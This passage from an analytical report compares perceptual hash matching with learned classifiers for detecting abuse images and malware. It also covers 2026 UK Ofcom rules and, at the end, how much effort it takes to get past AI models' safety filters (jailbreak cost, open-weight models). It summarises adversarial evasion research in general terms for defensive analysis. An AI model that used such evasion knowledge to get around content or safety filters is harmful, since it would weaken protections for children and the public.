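The first day of the Christchurch uploads included about 1.5 million copies of some 800 variants, which puts the limit at 99.9%. Facebook blocked only 80% at upload because it took time to find the variants. For the images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, the limit would be 53% if none had already been on a list, but many had. If people generate pictures and share each one only once, U equals N and the limit is zero.

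When people share a generated image repeatedly, curators can add it to the hash list and the matcher can detect it like any other listed image. Known abuse images altered with AI, which NCMEC reports, are harder to match. An altered version might still match if its layout has barely changed, but none of these organisations has published how often that happens.

AI-generated material is growing fast from a small base. The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to CARE's *Online AI-generated child sexual abuse material increased in 2025* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before, as The Christian Institute's *AI-made child abuse videos see 260-fold increase* reports. The IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos that year, so these made up less than 2% of the total.

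NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, but most of them don't concern generated pictures that offenders were sharing. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. About 182,000 others involved people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. Since 2023 NCMEC has classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM.

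The selection effect applies here too. Software that compares uploads with a list finds old pictures much more readily than new ones, so these counts probably understate how much of the material in circulation is generated.

### Britain's 2026 rules

British regulators responded by extending hash matching to more services and more kinds of content, and by recommending tools that can find abuse images not yet on a hash list. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom publishes codes that describe how companies can meet their legal duties. The first codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, already called for hash matching to detect CSAM.

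Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), published on 18 May, recommended that certain services also use perceptual hash matching against intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom expects them to use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org, the leading hash list for such images. On 1 June a minister said that the measure means services are expected to use perceptual hash matching or "demonstrably equivalent tools", according to a transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026).

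Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) gave autumn 2026 as the measure's expected start. SWGfL, the charity that runs StopNCII.org, said platforms should have protection in place by 30 September. The measure covers explicit deepfakes, but someone must first find and list each one. Survivors quoted by STV News object that women still have to search the internet for pictures of themselves.

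Some lists built from victims' own submissions contain unverified hashes, meaning that nobody has confirmed what the pictures show. Someone might try to suppress a lawful picture by submitting its hash, without having to craft a collision. Ofcom therefore suggests that a person may need to check the first match with an unverified hash. It recommends more human review where operators use such hashes or have set a perceptual matcher to catch as many copies as possible. It also recognises a case for less review if checking would delay the removal of harmful pictures and the operator has good evidence that its matches are accurate.

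On 16 November the government laid broader changes before Parliament. The online safety minister, Ian Murray, explained in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026) that they extend hash matching for CSAM to pornography services and recommend it against terrorist material. They also recommend that some companies look for previously unidentified abuse images. This last measure addresses the gap that lets generated images through, but according to Martin it applies only to large platforms and to publicly shared content.

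DCMS's press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) presents these measures as laws that pornography sites must follow. Murray more precisely describes them as recommended ways to meet duties that the Act already imposes. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the final codes, which Martin expects to mean February 2027.

The new rules will leave fewer unchecked services for people who share known images without altering them. They don't make evasion harder for someone who has a local copy of the hash function, and they may make leaks more likely because more companies will hold the programs and the lists.

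The rules also leave most encrypted messages beyond the reach of matching. Ofcom said the Act gives it no power to regulate devices, so it could not require client-side scanning through the codes. For encrypted group chats, its guidance lets platforms judge a group by features such as its profile picture and description. Another part of the Act lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, even in private messages. The accuracy standards for accreditation came into force in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any tool that met them.

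## Fixed rules and learned detectors compared

Britain's new codes recommend that some large platforms look for abuse images that are not on any list of known images, which usually takes a learned classifier. The attacks on matchers may also be a warning about classifiers, depending on what causes the weakness. The cause could be hand-written rules, training, or leaving any detector unchanged where attackers can copy it. NeuralHash helps separate these explanations because it does the same job as PhotoDNA and PDQ but uses a trained network.

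### The same attack on both kinds of hash

Prokos and colleagues argued that PhotoDNA and PDQ were harder to attack than NeuralHash because an attacker could not calculate a gradient for them. A gradient measures how a small change to each adjustable value in the picture would change the hash distance, so an attacker can use it to work out which way to alter the picture.

Training a neural network also requires gradients, so every network comes with an efficient way to calculate all the slopes at once. For a function without one, the attacker has to estimate each slope by hashing the picture twice, once with the value nudged up and once with it nudged down. A full gradient for a picture with 1,000 adjustable values therefore takes 2,000 runs of the hash function. With a neural network, the same gradient takes about as much computation as a few runs.

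This argument matched what attackers could do in 2023, when they had PhotoDNA only as a leaked program, but it did not describe a lasting property of hand-designed hashes. The mathematical description by Deryck and colleagues showed that PhotoDNA had a usable gradient all along. Because the function is piecewise linear, its slopes are constant within each piece, which makes them easier to use than a typical network's. NeuralHash is not entirely smooth, because its last step turns each number into a 0 or a 1 and so has no useful slope. Zhang and colleagues replaced that step with a smooth curve while they searched for an alteration.

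Zhang and colleagues attacked four hashes with the same general method, and their evasion results seem at first to favour hand-designed hashes. The table gives the average number of search rounds in runs that measured image damage pixel by pixel.

| Hash | Origin | Gradient | Rounds to evade | Rounds to forge a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | Hand-designed | Estimated | 122 | 239 |
| PDQ | Hand-designed | Estimated | 79 | 65 |
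| PhotoDNA | Hand-designed | Estimated | 138 | 551 |
| NeuralHash | Learned | Exact | 19 | 762 |

Evading PhotoDNA took about seven times as many rounds as evading NeuralHash. But the attacker had exact gradients for NeuralHash and only estimates for the other three hashes, including PhotoDNA, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the hash and how much from the attacker's access.

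The amount of work in a round also varies. In the team's timed runs, a round took nearly four seconds for PDQ and just over one second for PhotoDNA, on different processors. The team attacked NeuralHash on a powerful graphics card.

The targets also differed in difficulty. To count an evasion as successful, the team required 17 changed bits for NeuralHash, about 35% of the usual distance between unrelated pictures, and 92 for PDQ, about 72%. Under the same thresholds, a forger had to close only 28% of that distance for PDQ but 65% for NeuralHash. This probably explains much of why PDQ was the quickest to forge and NeuralHash the slowest. NeuralHash was also the only one of the four on which some forgeries failed, even with exact gradients.

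Fairer comparisons show no consistent advantage for either kind. When Madden and colleagues gave an attacker the same limited access to three hashes, PhotoDNA was the easiest to evade, followed by NeuralHash, the learned one, and then PDQ. With full access, attackers evade both PhotoDNA and NeuralHash almost every time. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also found similar rates of chance matches for these two when they hashed portraits. The particular design matters, but an operator can infer little about how hard a hash is to attack from whether engineers or a training procedure produced it.

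With a learned detector, the defender has the extra option of retraining. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding pictures made by their attack to NeuralHash's training data as a quick remedy. Updating the function might be quick, but the operator would also have to rebuild the list of hashes, which would not be. Randomised matching, as in *Double Down on Defense*, avoids retraining but had little effect on some attackers.

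### Judging pictures that nobody has listed

A matcher flags only hashes within a small distance of a listed hash, so even a list of five million PDQ hashes leaves almost every possible hash unflagged. An evader starts with an image whose hash is on the list, can estimate how far that hash must move to avoid a match, and is almost certainly safe beyond that distance. A forger has to bring an image's hash within the matching distance of a listed one.

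A classifier gives every picture a score, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the operator chooses the cut-off that divides pictures into two groups. An evader may not know where that boundary is, and moving away from one known picture may not take a picture across it. A forger has an easier target than with a matcher, because a forged picture can cross the boundary at any point.

The boundary can be very close to pictures it should exclude. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) attacked the classifier that LAION, a group that compiles public image collections, uses to recognise sexually explicit pictures. An attacker with full access reduced its accuracy on explicit pictures to 0%. Another detector compared each picture with a small pool of examples, using a network trained to resist attacks. It held up much better against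 a weaker attack but made more mistakes on harmless pictures. These experiments concern explicit pictures in general, not abuse images.

Abuse images are harder to study. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated CSAM, accurate classifiers need real offender data, which most organisations can't access, and those that can have no public benchmark to test against. Attack researchers can use harmless pictures to test a hash function, but not to test whether a classifier recognises abuse, so outsiders know much less about how these classifiers fail.

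Learned detectors have difficulty even with part of the task, recognising children. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested whether removing pictures of children from an image generator's training data would stop it from producing abuse images. The experiment used pictures of children wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for abuse images. Even the best of many combinations of leading child detectors filtered too poorly to make the stand-in difficult to generate. The people who judged the pictures sometimes disagreed about whether one showed a child wearing glasses. A matcher avoids this problem because analysts judge each picture before listing it.

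On a large service, classifiers also produce more false alarms than hash matching. At the scale of Microsoft's scanning in 2024, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless picture in 1,000 would produce 9.6 million false alarms, or about 370 for each item the company identified as CSAM. A stricter cut-off would reduce the number but let more abuse images through. Reviewers would also find some of the errors harder to settle, because a picture of a kitten that matches a listed hash is obviously a mistake, but a person's age may not be obvious from a photograph.

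### What happened to Gmail's file checker

Malware filters also combine lists with learned models, and researchers can legally test them on real malware. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Gmail's filter, with Google's permission, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware. A neural network, Magika, then helps identify the file type and choose a specialised scanner. The team assumed that an attacker could get past the signatures with a new file, much as a newly generated abuse image gets past a hash list.

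Magika identifies file types and doesn't judge whether a file is malicious, but someone who fools it can send malware to the wrong scanner. Google had published the model, and Gmail used the same weights. With those weights, the researchers could make Magika misidentify files in any of the seven common formats they tested, and the files still worked. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. The researchers also got one malicious document through Gmail to their own account, after making further changes to get past other checks.

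The team then measured how much protection Google would gain by running a private model that differed from the public one.

| What the attacker had | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model in use | 10 | 90% |
| One model retrained from a different random start | 10 | 35% |
| 512 retrained models, against a target that scrambles its input with a secret key | 50 | 20% |

Retraining alone gave limited protection. More than a third of the attacks still worked on a model the attacker had never seen, and attackers who trained more substitute models succeeded almost as often as they would have with the real model. Choosing different parts of each file for the private model to read also failed against an attacker with enough computing power to train up to 4,096 variants, who could succeed more than 90% of the time.

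Training the model on examples of the attack reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered changes of up to 15 bytes. Attackers could then succeed by changing more bytes than the training had covered.

Google adopted the secret key. Before Magika reads a file, the system scrambles the bytes with a single round of a standard encryption method, which takes less than a microsecond. The improvement is substantial, but Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes, and a malicious file does not have to look unchanged to a person. An attacker who can change far more than 50 bytes may therefore achieve a success rate above 20%. Someone who obtained the private model and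 its key could also attack it directly.

Attacks prepared on one public classifier work unevenly on commercial products. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used several programs to alter malware, some of them trained to fool a public classifier, EMBER. The programs lowered EMBER's scores effectively, but most of the ten leading antivirus products resisted the altered files well. Some of the other products on VirusTotal, a service that runs 70 scanners on a file, missed the altered files fairly consistently. Antivirus products typically use more than a classifier, so other checks may explain why the leading ones resisted.

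### Comparing the cost of an attack

The table compares matchers with learned classifiers on the components of attack effort and on coverage, errors and repair. The figures come from different experiments and show the kind of effort involved, so they aren't a ranking of the two.

| Component | Matcher | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Copies of listed items | New and known items in a category |
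| Typical errors | Misses heavily altered copies; matches pictures with a similar layout | Misses unfamiliar examples; flags borderline ones |
| Knowledge an evader needs | The hash function, but not the list | The model, or data for training substitutes |
| Queries without a local copy | Not measured on a live service that reports matches | 225 to 311 per picture on one commercial detector |
| Computing time | Seconds or minutes for PhotoDNA, given its description | Small with the model; hundreds or thousands of substitutes without it |
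| What the attacker must preserve | The appearance of one picture | The harmful content or function, in any form |
| Reuse of a success | Until someone lists the altered copy | Until the operator retrains, and sometimes afterwards |
| Repairing one evasion | Add a hash to the list | Retrain, or add the item to a separate list |
| Repairing the weakness | Change the function and hash all the originals again | Retrain and replace the model |

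The two differ most in how they are repaired. A matcher can block an altered picture as soon as a curator finds it, even if no one understands how the alteration worked. But the attacker's program still works on every other picture until the operator replaces both the hash function and the hash list. A classifier has no stored hashes that depend on its previous version, so Google could put a modified Magika into Gmail without recomputing anything it had stored about earlier malware.

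This advantage depends on having training data. Google can collect malware freely, but an organisation that isn't allowed to hold abuse images can't retrain a classifier on them. Old attacks may also still work on a retrained model, as 35% of those on Magika did, so an operator has to test each replacement against them.

Imitations can help attackers against both classifiers and hash matchers. Substitutes for Magika produced attacks that worked on the classifier itself, and attacks that evade a matcher often carry over too. The imitation of PhotoDNA that Prokos and colleagues trained produced no working attacks, but they were trying to forge a particular hash. Evading a matcher is more like the attacks on Magika, which only needed to produce the wrong file type.

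### A matcher and a classifier in series

An operator can run a matcher first and pass every picture that doesn't match to a classifier. An evader then has to get past both, and how much protection the classifier adds depends on whether the two detectors miss the same pictures.

Suppose the matcher misses a share m of listed pictures and the classifier misses a share c. The share that gets past both is

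mc + ρ√(m(1 − m)c(1 − c))

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of miss. It is zero if a miss by one detector has no bearing on a miss by the other, and positive if the same pictures tend to defeat both. The table applies the formula to 1,000 uploads of listed pictures, assuming that the matcher misses 20% and the classifier 30%. The last row shows 1,000 uploads of new pictures.

| Uploads | Missed by the matcher | Missed by the classifier | Missed by both |
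|---|---|---|---|
| Listed pictures, independent misses | 200 | 300 | 60 |
| Listed pictures, correlation of 0.5 | 200 | 300 | 152 |
| Listed pictures, strongest possible correlation | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| New pictures | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |

If the classifier's misses are independent of the matcher's, it catches 140 of the 200 pictures the matcher missed. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, it catches only 48, although its overall miss rate is the same. At the strongest possible correlation, it catches none. The correlation doesn't matter for new pictures, because the matcher can't find any of them.

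The two detectors' misses are probably correlated. An alteration strong enough to change a picture's layout may also hide details that a classifier uses, and a person trying to evade one detector may try to evade both. The studies of attacks on hashes did not test a classifier as well, so they give no value for ρ. An adaptive attacker with copies of both detectors could search for a single alteration that evades both, which would raise the miss rates as well as the correlation.

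A system's design can also make one stage's failure cause another to fail. In Gmail, Magika helps decide which scanner examines a file, so fooling it can prevent the right scanner from running. Multiplying the two stages' miss rates would therefore badly overstate the protection. If the matcher and the classifier each examined every picture, fooling one couldn't stop the other from running.

Adding a classifier also adds its false alarms. If the matcher wrongly flags one harmless picture in a million and the classifier one in 1,000, the pair will wrongly flag about 1,001 per million, nearly all because of the classifier. An operator could instead require both to flag a picture before acting. In the example this would remove most false alarms, but the system would never act on a new picture, and if the two detectors' misses were independent, it would fail to act on 440 of the 1,000 listed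 pictures. If the misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would overlap more and that number would fall to 348.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose pairing the matcher with a classifier trained to recognise signs of tampering. Because the classifier wouldn't need to recognise abuse, its developers could train it on harmless pictures. The researchers didn't test one, and an attacker who knew about it could adjust the alteration to avoid leaving those signs.

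### Filters on AI models

Companies that run AI models train them to refuse harmful requests, and some add classifiers that check requests or answers. Hash matching may be a precedent for these safeguards, because people who want a forbidden answer also have a reason to look for weaknesses.

A learned classifier resembles a hash function in some ways. It is just as deterministic once its operator stops changing it, and attackers can share what works against it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a way past the safeguards that would work across many requests related to biological misuse. This took ten minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one.

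This increase of about 40 times shows that safeguards can become harder to defeat, but it compares two different tasks. The expert exploited a publicly known weakness in the earlier system but had to develop a new attack on the later one. Once someone published the seven-hour attack, the next person might need only minutes, unless the company had fixed the weakness.

Having a copy of a model makes its safeguards much easier to defeat, as it did for NeuralHash. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run it privately and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't repair copies that other people hold. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies (2025) said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* warns that even using a perfect child detector to clean the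 training data might not stop people from producing abuse images with an open-weight model.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Someone evading a matcher must end up with a picture that looks the same. A malware writer can change a program's appearance completely as long as it still runs. Someone misusing an AI model has even more freedom, because any wording will do if it produces a useful answer. Evidence from image matching may therefore understate how many ways there are around a text filter.

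Checking whether a model's answer is useful is harder than checking an altered photograph. A person can see at a glance that the photograph is intact, but a novice may not know whether dangerous technical advice is correct. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its success rates measure whether a model complied, not whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it.

The attacks also differ in reach. An altered picture helps people share only that picture, while one general method of getting past an AI model's safeguards may work on many requests. The program that alters pictures is a closer equivalent to such a method, since it works on any picture until the hash function changes.

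A company that hosts its model doesn't have to give anyone the filter. Attackers have to send it requests, which the company can log, and they may lose their accounts if they send too many suspicious ones. In this respect, a hosted filter is more like hash matching on a server than scanning on a phone. PhotoDNA had the same protection until its program leaked. A hosted filter could leak as well, but its operator could retrain it without rebuilding a list of hashes. It is uncertain how much retraining would help, because attacks developed on the old version might still work.

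Forging a PhotoDNA match became much quicker while the function stayed the same, whereas the institute's figures for the effort needed to attack AI models rose within six months. Those figures come from two different systems, so they don't show how the effort needed to attack one unchanged filter changes over time.

The cost of getting past learned safeguards varies widely, even among those that companies host themselves. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions in July. It found no general way past the safeguards of two of them for less than an estimated $14,000, while the safeguards of the other two each failed for under $300. More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. In the results Davies presented, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute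 attributes such differences in resistance mainly to how much work a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which of its systems it chooses to protect.
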